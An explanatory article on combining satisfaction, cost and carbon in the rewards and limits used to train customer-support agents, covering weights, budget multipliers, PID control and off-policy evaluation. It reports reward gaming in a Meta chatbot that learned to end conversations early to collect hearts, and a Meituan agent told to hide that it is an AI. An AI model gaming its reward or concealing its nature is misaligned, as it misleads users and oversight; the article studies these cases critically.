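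Normalising each objective separately changes the exchange rates between them, so equal weights can imply different trade-offs in each group. In a group with one apology, one voucher and one re-delivery, the standard deviations are 0.21 points, 3.30 euros and 0.94 kg. Giving the three normalised objectives equal weight is the same as setting a to 0.062 and b to 0.22 in the original formula, which prices carbon at 3,500 euros per tonne. If the next group contains only apologies and vouchers, carbon doesn't vary and drops out of the comparison.

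A firm can keep the rates stable by measuring each objective's mean and spread once and keeping those numbers fixed. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) takes these measurements before training a medical language model, partly because reward statistics swing widely while the model is changing fast. Fixed numbers go out of date, but they let the firm know how its weights trade one objective against another.

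The experiments don't settle which method is best, because each research team found that its own worked best. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, their method, separate normalisation, raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Skipping the division by the standard deviation was worse, since the model never learned the required format. On programming tests by Hu and colleagues, GRPO and separate normalisation scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other for three of four model sizes. Hu and colleagues' own method, which bases the size of the update on correlations between the rewards, had the highest average at all four sizes.

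Even a clearly defined weight may have little effect on behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by less than 1.5 percentage points on a set of hard competition problems. The share changed clearly only when the weight reached 0.25. Their explanation is that writing a short answer is much easier than finding a correct one, so the model learned to be brief almost regardless of the weight. A support agent might similarly learn to issue fewer vouchers, because that is easier than reducing the causes of spoiled orders.

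### Comfort, cost and carbon in buildings

Building control offers some of the clearest tests of a score that combines service, cost and carbon. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), contestants write one controller to heat and cool many simulated buildings. The score weights comfort at 0.6, energy cost at 0.2 and carbon at 0.2. A room lowers the comfort score when its temperature leaves an agreed band, and lowers it more when more people are in the room. The penalty grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 degrees and faster after that, so a controller can't raise its score by no longer heating or cooling a room.

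*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) used the contest to test whether a weight that works in some buildings also works in others. The controller predicted room temperatures and chose the settings with the lowest combined penalty for energy, carbon and discomfort. The study compared several weights for the discomfort penalty with a version that treated the comfort band as a hard limit. The best weight scored 0.2% better than the hard limit on the 30 training scenarios, but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings.

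Results varied widely around the average. The weight did as well as the limit in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore but 11.6% worse in Phoenix. Where keeping rooms comfortable takes more energy, a weight that was just high enough in the training buildings becomes too low, and the controller saves money by letting rooms leave the band. A weight ten times larger matched the limit everywhere. The delivery firm could have the same problem if it tuned its weights in a compact city and used them in the countryside, where each re-delivery takes longer.

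Chen and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning controller directly on the contest's score. The score weighted comfort about four times as heavily as needed to make comfort worth its cost, yet the controller never learned to keep the rooms comfortable. Its comfort loss fell to about a quarter of its early value, then climbed almost all the way back. Chen and colleagues suspect that sharing a single reward across all rooms made it hard for the controller to learn which room had caused the loss. They had only two or three training runs, but the result suggests that a score can rank outcomes correctly and still be a poor signal to learn from.

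All of this evidence comes from simulation. Goldfeder and colleagues plan to try the winning controllers in real buildings after the contest.

### Love reactions at Meta

No published study appears to describe a deployed language-model agent trained on customer satisfaction, cost and sustainability together. Companies may train such agents without publishing the work. The closest detailed account with real users comes from Meta, which trained a chatbot on user reactions, helpfulness and safety, but not on cost or carbon.

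Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, looked for a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and related to whether people kept using the chatbot. They chose the Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but among the signals they compared, it correlated most strongly with whether a user was still active in the second week. That correlation came from ordinary use, so it can't establish that training for more hearts would make more people return.

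The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart (a Love reaction). Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Only the ratios matter, so hearts made up 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight. Each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than three parts of one reply's score.

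In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the results were:

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from separate offline tests, in which safety also fell by a similar amount in both trained versions. But the paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% loss.

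The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain of 9.7% has a p-value of 0.034, but the researchers calculated that value as if every prompt were independent. They assigned users to versions at random, and one user can send many prompts, so correcting for this might make the result statistically insignificant.

The farewells were a way of gaming the reward. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the training data. The model with the highest weight learned to end conversations early. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again at the next message. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues report no visible gaming at a weight of 0.1, although the share of replies with "bye" had already almost tripled.

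This habit would be harmful in a support agent, which often finds out what went wrong by asking a follow-up question. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the problem. But a lower weight leaves the faulty incentive in place. They suggest that future work count the heart only when the reply also scores well on helpfulness.

### Other ways to combine objectives

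A condition of this kind changes the form of the score as well as its weights. Suppose the delivery firm leaves out carbon again and gives each action a cost score of 1 − cost/12. The apology gets 0.92, the voucher 0.50 and re-delivery 0.25. Adding satisfaction gives totals of 1.32, 1.20 and 1.15, so the apology scores highest. If the firm counts the cost score only when satisfaction is at least 0.65, the apology's total falls to 0.40 and the voucher has the highest total.

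Liu and colleagues tried this in their mathematics experiment by rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect. The drawback is that an action just below the threshold, with a satisfaction of 0.64, would lose its entire cost score, so small errors in the ratings could change which action the agent learns. A firm can also take an objective out of the score and enforce it as a limit.

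Another option is to score each action by its lowest score on any objective. With satisfaction and the cost scores above, the lowest scores are 0.40 for the apology, 0.50 for the voucher and 0.25 for re-delivery, so the voucher wins even though no weighted sum of satisfaction and cost would select it. The result still depends on the scale. If the firm calculated the cost score as 1 − cost/9, the voucher's lowest score would be 0.33 and the apology would win. Improving an objective that isn't the lowest also has no effect, so raising satisfaction with the voucher to 0.80 at the same cost would not change its score.

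A firm that can't agree on weights could keep several policies and choose between them later. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding a small portfolio in which, for every set of weights, at least one policy comes close to the best possible score. The method lays out a grid of weights, trains a new policy only where it can't prove that an existing one is good enough, and then removes any that are redundant. In a test with four objectives, the grid had 14,911 sets of weights, but the method trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five.

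So few policies can be enough because large changes in weights often leave behaviour the same. With b at 0.05, the delivery firm needs only three policies to cover every value of a. In a safety test with two objectives, Kim and colleagues found that weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produced almost the same answer to one prompt as weights of 0 and 1, while weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 produced a different one. A developer who spaces the weights evenly can therefore get several nearly identical policies and miss a useful alternative.

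The portfolio misses the same policies that the weighted sum misses. If the firm ignored carbon, the method would return only a policy that always re-delivers and one that always apologises, so the managers would never see the voucher as an option.

### Who should set the weights?

In the studies above, the people who built the system or organised the contest usually chose the weights. Goldfeder and colleagues fix them at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for all contestants without deriving the numbers. Li and Zhang used a simulator from the same line of work whose default weight for comfort was only 0.2. The two scores define comfort differently, so the weights aren't strictly comparable. Both sets are judgments about how much discomfort is acceptable in return for lower bills and emissions, and neither follows from physics.

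Engineers can work out which weights produce a given result, but they have no special authority to decide how much a customer's satisfaction is worth. A weight of 0.05 also looks like a technical setting that nobody else needs to check. At the delivery firm, the finance department would probably favour a high value for a and the support team a low one. Customers couldn't set it either, since each would prefer re-delivery at the firm's expense. People affected by the emissions have no part in the decision.

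Managers will find it easier to choose between outcomes than between weights. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike the model that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. The firm could instead show its managers the share of customers who get each response, the average satisfaction, the monthly cost and the tonnes of carbon under each candidate policy. It should include options, such as the voucher, that no weighted sum would have suggested. Once the managers have chosen, engineers can look for a score that leads the agent to that policy.

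Carbon is a partial exception, because the firm has a reason to set one price for it centrally. If the support agent gives up 1,000 euros of value to avoid a tonne of emissions while the route planner gives up only 100, the firm could avoid more for the same money by shifting spending from the support agent to the route planner.

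## When should an objective be a limit instead of part of the score?

Few finance departments could say what a point of customer satisfaction is worth in euros, but most know how much they can spend. The delivery firm could therefore give its agent a budget instead of a weight on cost. The agent should make customers as satisfied as possible while the average case costs at most 5 euros:

maximise E[S] subject to E[cost] ≤ 5

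In this constrained problem, satisfaction stays in the score and cost becomes a limit. E is the average over all cases under the agent's policy. The example again leaves out carbon to keep things simple.

An objective should be a limit when reaching a certain level matters but doing better than that is worth little. For example, under a budget of 5 euros per case, the agent gains nothing by spending only 3, so it will use the whole budget whenever spending pleases customers. A firm that also values unspent money should keep the limit and give cost a small weight in the score.

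Limits can also carry over to new conditions better than weights, as Chen and colleagues' comfort limit did in new buildings.

### Turning the budget into a price

Reinforcement learning raises a single number, so the usual method converts the limit into a penalty. The penalty rate is called a multiplier, written λ, and the combined score is

L = E[S] − λ × (E[cost] − 5)

To see why this represents the budget, imagine an opponent who chooses λ ≥ 0 to make L as low as possible. If the agent overspends, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the agent stays under budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to satisfaction. The agent's best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest satisfaction among policies within the budget.

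*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem as a game of this kind. The best value is the same whichever player moves first, provided that some policy stays strictly under the limit. The delivery firm meets this condition because apologising to everyone costs 1 euro, which is under its budget. If the budget were 0.80 euros, no policy would stay under the limit, and the multiplier would rise forever.

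The opponent lowers L by raising λ when cost is over budget and reducing it when there is slack. This gives the update

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step × (average cost − budget))

Taking the maximum with zero keeps the penalty from becoming a bonus for spending. While λ is fixed, the budget only adds a constant, so the agent maximises S − λ × cost. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, except that the budget now determines the weight.

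With 5 euros per case, the best possible average satisfaction is 0.65, which the firm gets by re-delivering half the orders and apologising for the rest. With 6 euros, it would be 0.7125. The correct multiplier is the difference, 0.0625 points per euro. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, uses the economists' term "shadow price" for this multiplier. If managers think a euro is worth more than 0.0625 points, they have set the budget too high.

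### Why the agent never settles

Suppose the firm starts with a multiplier of zero and a step of 0.01, and trains the agent fully in each round. Every case then gets the action with the highest score:

| Round | Multiplier | Apology | Voucher | Re-delivery | Action taken | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Re-delivery | 9 euros |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Re-delivery | 9 euros |
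| 3 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Apology | 1 euro |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Re-delivery | 9 euros |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Apology | 1 euro |

From the second round on, cost alternates between 9 euros and 1 euro. Average cost is exactly 5 euros and average satisfaction is 0.65, the best possible result, but the agent's behaviour never settles. A customer whose order spoils in one round gets a new delivery, and a customer with the same problem in the next round gets an apology.

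A smaller step doesn't help much. With a step of 0.001, the multiplier eventually alternates between 0.060 and 0.064, and the agent still switches completely each time. The agent also re-delivers every order for 16 rounds instead of two before the first correction.

Setting the multiplier to exactly 0.0625 wouldn't solve the problem either. At that value, an apology and a re-delivery have the same score, so a policy that re-delivers everything at 9 euros ties with one that meets the budget. Ding and colleagues use the established name "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

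*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a zone between them. The robot can do this by choosing at random between the two moves open to it at each point. But if time in each area is combined into a single score with fixed weights, some policy that never visits one of the regions scores at least as well, whatever the weights are.

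Their solution is to train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, and to keep updating the multiplier while the agent is in use. They prove that the whole sequence of actions then meets the limit in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, but the proof doesn't cover the policy at any single step. If the delivery firm stopped updating the multiplier after round 4 and released that version, it would pay 9 euros per case from then on.

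In practice, training changes a policy gradually, so the swings look more like waves. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The large penalty then pushes cost well below the limit, and the multiplier takes time to fall again. They saw such swings, or costs that overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach a goal while avoiding hazards.

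### Damping the swings

The plain update adds up past overspending, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues added the two other parts of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a very common method in industry:

multiplier = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The developer chooses the three K values. Suppose K_I is 0.01 and the other two are 0.02. Average cost has just risen from 5.50 to 6 euros, and the accumulated excess is 4 euros. The multiplier is 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.07. If cost returns to 5 euros in the next round, the proportional and derivative terms drop to zero and the multiplier falls to 0.04. The plain update would have given 0.04 in both rounds, which is too weak a response in the first round, when cost was too high.

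The proportional term responds as soon as cost exceeds the limit and stops when cost falls back to it. The derivative term responds when cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. The integral term is still necessary because it is the only one that keeps a penalty in place when cost is exactly at the limit. Without that penalty, cost would climb again.

In Stooke and colleagues' tests, the proportional term removed most of the swings and kept rewards high across a wide range of settings. A much larger K_I also removed the swings, but it made the penalty jump between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term kept costs from overshooting the limit.

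Like weights, these settings depend on the scale of the reward. If the firm scored satisfaction from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the correct multiplier would be 6.25. Under the plain update with a step of 0.01, the agent would then re-deliver everything for 157 rounds before changing its behaviour. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part.

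A PID controller alone can't settle the agent in the table, because no multiplier makes an all-or-nothing agent spend 5 euros per case. The agent also needs graded action probabilities, which change smoothly as the scores change. One way is to make each action's probability proportional to

exp((S − λ × cost) / τ)

where a larger τ spreads the choices more evenly. With τ at 0.1 and the plain update, average cost runs 8.60, 7.58, 5.39, 4.95 and then 5.01 euros, and it stays close to 5. The agent ends up apologising in 39% of cases, sending a voucher in 30% and re-delivering in 31%. Average satisfaction is 0.646, so stability costs only 0.004 points. With τ at 0.05, the same step is too large and the swings return.

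Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They add a bonus for spreading probability across actions and a small term that holds the multiplier down, which makes the policy itself converge, not just its average. The final policy is slightly off the true optimum, but developers can make it meet the real limit by setting a slightly tighter one in training. The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model also keeps probabilities graded, so language models are probably less likely to switch between actions completely than the agent in the table.

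### Vouchers at Meituan

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, has tested a limit of this kind in customer support. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called InteractCS-RL to train agents to handle complaints about late, damaged, missing or incorrect food. The agents could talk to the customer or issue one voucher per conversation, but couldn't refund or replace an order. The researchers wanted them to issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

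The researchers used language models to extract customer profiles from anonymised support logs, then had a language model play those customers. A profile included a level of cooperation, from hostile to proactive and polite, and a demand, such as a full refund or just an acknowledgment. The hard test had more uncooperative customers than the easy one, and most of its customers insisted on a full refund, which the agent had no power to give. After each conversation, the simulated customer rated it from 1 to 5.

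The reward for each turn combined the customer's final rating, a grade from a judge model and a penalty if the agent issued a voucher in that turn. The judge model checked whether the reply suited the customer and the stage of the conversation, was well written and followed the business rules. The penalty was equal to the multiplier, which a PID controller adjusted based on how the voucher rate compared with 30%.

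| Model | Satisfaction, hard | Voucher rate, hard | Satisfaction, easy | Voucher rate, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| 14B, trained on example conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| 7B, InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| 14B, InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The model with 14 billion parameters (14B) had the highest satisfaction in both tests and stayed under the limit. The comparison with GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, is less fair than it looks because Gao and colleagues, in the instructions they print, ask the agent to control costs but don't mention the 30% limit. An agent handling one conversation also has no access to the number of vouchers produced in other conversations.

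The researchers also trained the 7B model with different penalties and compared the results on the hard test:

| Penalty for vouchers | Satisfaction | Voucher rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Set by PID controller | 2.74 | 30.8% |

A simpler multiplier update without PID gave a voucher rate of 34.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that PID control keeps the agent close to the limit and leads to the highest satisfaction.

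In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, the 7B model went over the budget limit in both tests, by 0.8 and 4.6 percentage points. The conference summary's description of the method as "strictly enforcing a budget" is therefore too strong.

The tests are also too small to separate some of the methods. Each voucher rate comes from 240 conversations, three with each of 80 simulated customers. If the conversations were independent, a rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The 3.7-point gap between the PID controller and the simpler update is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 4.3 points. The 14B model's rate of 27.5% could come from an agent whose true rate is slightly above 30%.

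The model without a penalty had lower satisfaction than the one with a limit, which is also odd. Removing a limit can't lower the best satisfaction an agent could reach, so either training fell short of that best or the difference is noise. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The fixed penalty did worst, but the researchers report only one version of it, and a smaller penalty might have come closer to 30%.

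There is better evidence that the controller responds to its target. In training runs with limits of 20% and 30%, voucher rates ended at about 20% and 28%. Under the 20% limit, the agent began issuing more vouchers again partway through training, and the multiplier rose sharply a second time until the rate fell.

The PID formula that Gao and colleagues use also differs from the one by Stooke and colleagues because it adds the three terms to the old multiplier instead of replacing the multiplier with their sum. As printed, the proportional term therefore accumulates over time, as in the plain update, and the derivative term has the same effect as Stooke and colleagues' proportional term. A developer who copied settings from one formula to the other would get a different controller.

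The satisfaction scores are harder to interpret than the voucher rates because a language model produced them. Gao and colleagues used one model to simulate customers in training and another in testing, which makes it less likely that the agent merely learned the patterns of a single simulator. But they acknowledge that real customers may behave in ways a simulator misses. The voucher rate measures how often the agent issues vouchers but not how much they are worth, so two agents with the same rate could have very different costs.

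### Averages, single cases and fixed rules

The limits discussed so far apply to an average, so cheap cases can offset expensive ones. At the delivery firm, a case that costs 1 euro and another that costs 9 euros together meet a 5-euro average limit. If the limit applied to each case separately, the firm could only apologise, and satisfaction would fall from 0.65 to 0.40.

This offsetting is usually harmless for a budget, because the firm pays the total, but it is a serious problem when the limit concerns harm. Safe RLHF, for example, trains a language model to be helpful while limiting the average harmfulness of its answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the offsetting "safety compensation" and reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training.

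The proposed remedy sets the harm score of every safe answer to zero before averaging. In the firm's example, one case is 4 euros under the limit and the other is 4 euros over, so the average is zero. If the firm first replaces the −4 with zero, the average excess is 2 euros, and it reaches zero only if no case is over the limit. With this change, only a few answers per batch remained unsafe.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also ignores negative values, but only after averaging, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. It argues that enforcing the limit on every answer would make training depend on the worst violation and become brittle.

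A limit that has to hold in every situation also needs more than one multiplier. A single multiplier may set too weak a penalty for an angry customer with a large order and a needlessly strong one for a routine case. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each situation. The network can set the wrong multiplier, particularly in rare cases, so this makes violations less common but doesn't rule them out.

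An actual ban has to be enforced outside the model. Suppose the law requires the firm to verify a customer's identity before sending money. If the firm subtracts 0.5 from the reward for skipping the check, the agent still gains whenever skipping it raises the satisfaction score by more than 0.5. For this reason, Tang and colleagues argue that authorisation can't be just a penalty. Their framework applies budgets to expected totals and also requires every action to be on a list of permitted actions.

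They keep that list in a ledger, separate from the model's own estimates. The ledger records what the agent may do, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as a customer giving or withdrawing consent, can change it. A friendly message doesn't count as consent, however confident the model is that the customer would agree. When permission is missing, the agent can still ask for it.

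At the delivery firm, the payment software could refuse any transfer without a recorded identity check, whatever the agent requested. A payment system could also enforce Meituan's limit of one voucher per conversation by rejecting the second voucher. Gao and colleagues put that limit in the agent's instructions and checked compliance afterwards.

#### Choosing a limit for each purpose

A limit on the average suits a compensation budget, but the measured average should be below the limit by some margin, because a sample can understate the agent's true average cost. Suppose 400 test cases cost an average of 4.90 euros, with a standard deviation of 4 euros. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 5.23 euros, so the test hasn't shown that the agent meets the budget. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds a requirement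 of this kind into training, because Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee any particular probability that the trained model will meet its limit.

The firm may also want a ceiling on each case. If no case could cost more than 6 euros, the agent could not re-deliver, and the best policy would be to send vouchers in 80% of cases and apologise in the rest. Average satisfaction would be 0.64 instead of 0.65, and far more customers with the same problem would get the same response. With only an average limit, the agent could also spend most of the money on some groups of customers and little on others.

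A carbon cap should apply to the total, because a kilogram emitted on Monday does the same damage as one emitted on Friday. A fixed limit per case can't guarantee a monthly cap of 5,000 kg, because the number of cases may rise. The firm should recalculate the limit as the month goes on. If the first 5,000 cases emitted 3,000 kg and the firm expects 5,000 more cases, those can emit 0.40 kg each on average.

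If the cap is binding, software outside the model also has to stop re-deliveries while the allowance still has 0.1 kg left for each expected case, since even an apology emits that much. Customers late in the month would then get worse service, which is a reason to adjust the limit early.

A legal duty usually needs a rule enforced by software outside the model, because nine lawful refunds don't make up for an unlawful one. Even a violation rate of 0.1% would mean ten unlawful cases among the delivery firm's 10,000 a month. Training can still teach the agent to follow the rule, so that the software rarely has to block it.

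Such a rule works only for what software can check. A payment system can verify that an identity check took place, but no simple filter can detect whether a reply misleads a customer. Sometimes the agent's instructions are the problem. Gao and colleagues told their agent never to reveal that it was an AI, and their evaluation awarded up to 4 of 28 communication points for hiding it. Where the law requires companies to disclose that an agent is an AI, this agent could stay within its voucher limit and still break the law in every conversation.

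## How does evidence from live use change the agent?

Once the delivery firm has set its weights and limits, it can score real cases and use them to change the agent. Mistakes in the log are the hardest to repair because every later stage of the learning loop depends on the log.

### What the log must contain

The log should record the case, the action, the version of the agent, and the probability that this version would take that action. For example, if a customer's strawberries arrive mouldy and the agent had a 0.30 probability of sending a voucher, the log should record 0.30 when it sends one.

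The firm can use the probability to work out how common such a record would be under a different policy. If the version that produced the record had a 0.30 probability of sending a voucher, and a new version would send one in the same case with probability 0.60, the record should count double, because 0.60 / 0.30 = 2. Statisticians call this ratio an importance weight. Developers use it in training and to predict how a new version would perform.

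In a language model, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small errors accumulate. Slight numerical differences between the software that serves a model and the software that trains it can make training unstable, according to *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in Cursor's coding model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. Rounding can lead the training software to pick different parts from those the serving software used, so Cursor stores the original choices and reuses them in training.

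Sometimes nobody can recover the probability that a system gave to its choice. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its developers logged probabilities for videos that their own model had recommended, but Kuaishou's older system was too complex to provide them. For records from the older system, they used the new model's current probability instead. The importance weight for those records is therefore always 1, so training treats the older system's choices as if the new model had made them.

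### Filtering and scoring

Filters should keep some records out of training, such as staff tests and duplicates. But they also determine which outcomes the agent never learns from. For instance, if the firm dropped every case where a payment request failed, training would never discourage faulty requests.

The firm then has to turn users' reactions into numbers. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its software. One is the share of the code the agent wrote that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

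Some business measures can't be calculated for a single case. Cost per resolved case, for example, would mean dividing by zero if the case is unresolved. Cognition, which makes coding agents, uses what it calls reward linearization to turn such a measure into a reward for each record. The delivery firm could do something similar. It spends 4.10 euros per case, so if it resolves 70% of cases, each resolution costs 5.86 euros. The reward could be 5.86 minus the cost of the case if the agent resolves it, and zero minus the cost if it doesn't. An apology that works then earns 4.86, an apology that fails earns −1, and a voucher that works earns −0.14. This reward averages zero under the current policy, so any policy with a positive average has a lower cost per resolution.

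### Calibrating a judge model against people

A judge model can score every case, but its scores may be systematically too high or too low. The firm can measure this by asking a random sample of customers for their own ratings.

Suppose the judge's average over 10,000 cases is 0.67. The firm calls 500 randomly chosen customers, whose average rating is 0.60. The judge's average for the same 500 cases is 0.68, so it scores 0.08 too high on average, and the corrected average for all cases is 0.59. If individual customer ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 500 calls alone would give a margin of error of about 0.026. If the gap between the judge's score and the customer's rating has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the corrected average has a margin of error of about 0.017.

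*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) applies a similar idea to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with data from over 15,000 users. The paper combines users' ratings with predictions from a model trained on their feedback, and reports confidence intervals 40% narrower than those from a standard A/B test. A standard test would need about 2.8 times as many ratings to match that precision.

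The sample has to be random. If the firm calibrated the judge only on customers who answer surveys, the correction might be wrong for everyone else.

A judge whose average rating is nearly correct can also teach the agent the wrong action. Suppose customers rate apologies 0.40, vouchers 0.70 and re-deliveries 0.90, but the judge rates them 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. Under the agent's current mix of actions, the judge's average is only 0.03 too high. But with weights of 0.05 on cost and carbon, the apology scores 0.445 and the voucher 0.395, so the agent would learn to apologise. With customers' real ratings, the voucher would score highest. The firm should compare the judge's ratings with customers' ratings separately for each action.

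It also has to repeat the comparison after each update. If the judge overrates warm apologies, training will produce more of them, and the old correction of 0.08 will be too small.

### Why training records must not decide the release

A new version usually scores better on the records used to develop it than it would on new ones. Suppose the firm writes 20 sets of instructions that all produce a true average satisfaction of 0.60, and tries each on 400 cases. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.30 across cases, each measured average has a standard error of 0.015. The best of the 20 will score about 0.628 by luck alone. If the firm uses the same cases to decide on a release, it will believe it has gained almost 0.03. On 400 new cases, that set's expected score is 0.60.

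Training the model's weights carries the same risk on a larger scale, because a model has billions of them and can fit chance patterns in the data. The firm should set aside the release cases before training begins. It should also put all of a customer's records in either the training set or the release cases, since two messages about the same order are nearly identical.

Published results don't always keep training and evaluation data separate. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to operate graphical programs and evaluated it on its training set. Adding a score for each step raised the agent's result from 0.31 to 0.33, which is weak evidence about how it would handle new tasks.

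Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Naman Jain (2026) explains that public test sets draw on open code that models may have seen in training, and that taking many tasks from internal code "reduces the risk". *Composer 2 Technical Report* claims that CursorBench avoids the problem completely. Jain's wording seems safer, because Cursor also trains its models on code and refreshes the test set only every few months.

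Fresh records don't help if the score is faulty. For example, the Meta chatbot that was prone to saying goodbye would have passed a release test based only on Love reactions. Jain says Cursor's developers check whether several measures move consistently in live use. This catches versions whose output scores well with an automated grader but works badly for programmers.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

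Before exposing customers to a new version, the firm can use off-policy evaluation to estimate its performance from cases that an old version handled. Suppose the old agent could only apologise or send a voucher, and it chose at random, with a 20% chance of a voucher in every case. The new policy would send vouchers 60% of the time.

| Action | Cases | Average satisfaction | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
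|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 200 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Apology | 800 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

Each voucher case counts three times and each apology counts half. The estimate is

(200 × 3 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.5 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 0.58

The old policy's average was 0.46, so the new one looks clearly better. But the estimate relies heavily on 200 cases. The effective sample size measures how much information is left after reweighting:

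(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25) = 500

The estimate is therefore roughly as precise as a direct average of 500 cases. If the new policy sent vouchers 95% of the time, the effective sample size would fall to about 221 cases.

The method needs the old agent's probability of sending a voucher in each individual case, not just its overall rate of 20%. Suppose half the customers were calm and half were angry, and the old agent sent vouchers to 30% of the calm ones and 10% of the angry ones. Calm customers rated a voucher at 0.80 and an apology at 0.58, while angry customers rated them at 0.40 and 0.26. These numbers produce the averages in the table, but the correct weights give an estimate of 0.528 for the new policy. The earlier estimate of 0.58 is too high because the old agent sent most of its vouchers to calm customers, who gave higher ratings.

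#### Actions the old agent never tried

Suppose the new policy would apologise in 40% of cases, send vouchers in 30% and re-deliver in 30%. The old agent never re-delivered an order, so calculating the weight for re-delivery would mean dividing by zero. The remaining cases give an estimate of 0.37. If the firm knew that customers rate re-delivery at 0.90, it could calculate the true value of 0.64.

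The weights add up to 700 instead of 1,000, a warning that ratings for re-deliveries are missing. Dividing by 700 raises the estimate to 0.53, but this assumes that re-deliveries please customers exactly as much as the other two actions do on average. Only exploration by the current agent can supply the missing ratings.

Free text causes a similar problem, because a new version rarely writes the same reply as the old one. If a reply has 100 tokens and the new version makes each token 5% more likely, the weight for the whole reply is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131. A few replies would dominate the estimate. The method works better for a few distinct actions, such as offering a voucher or apologizing, than for changes in wording.

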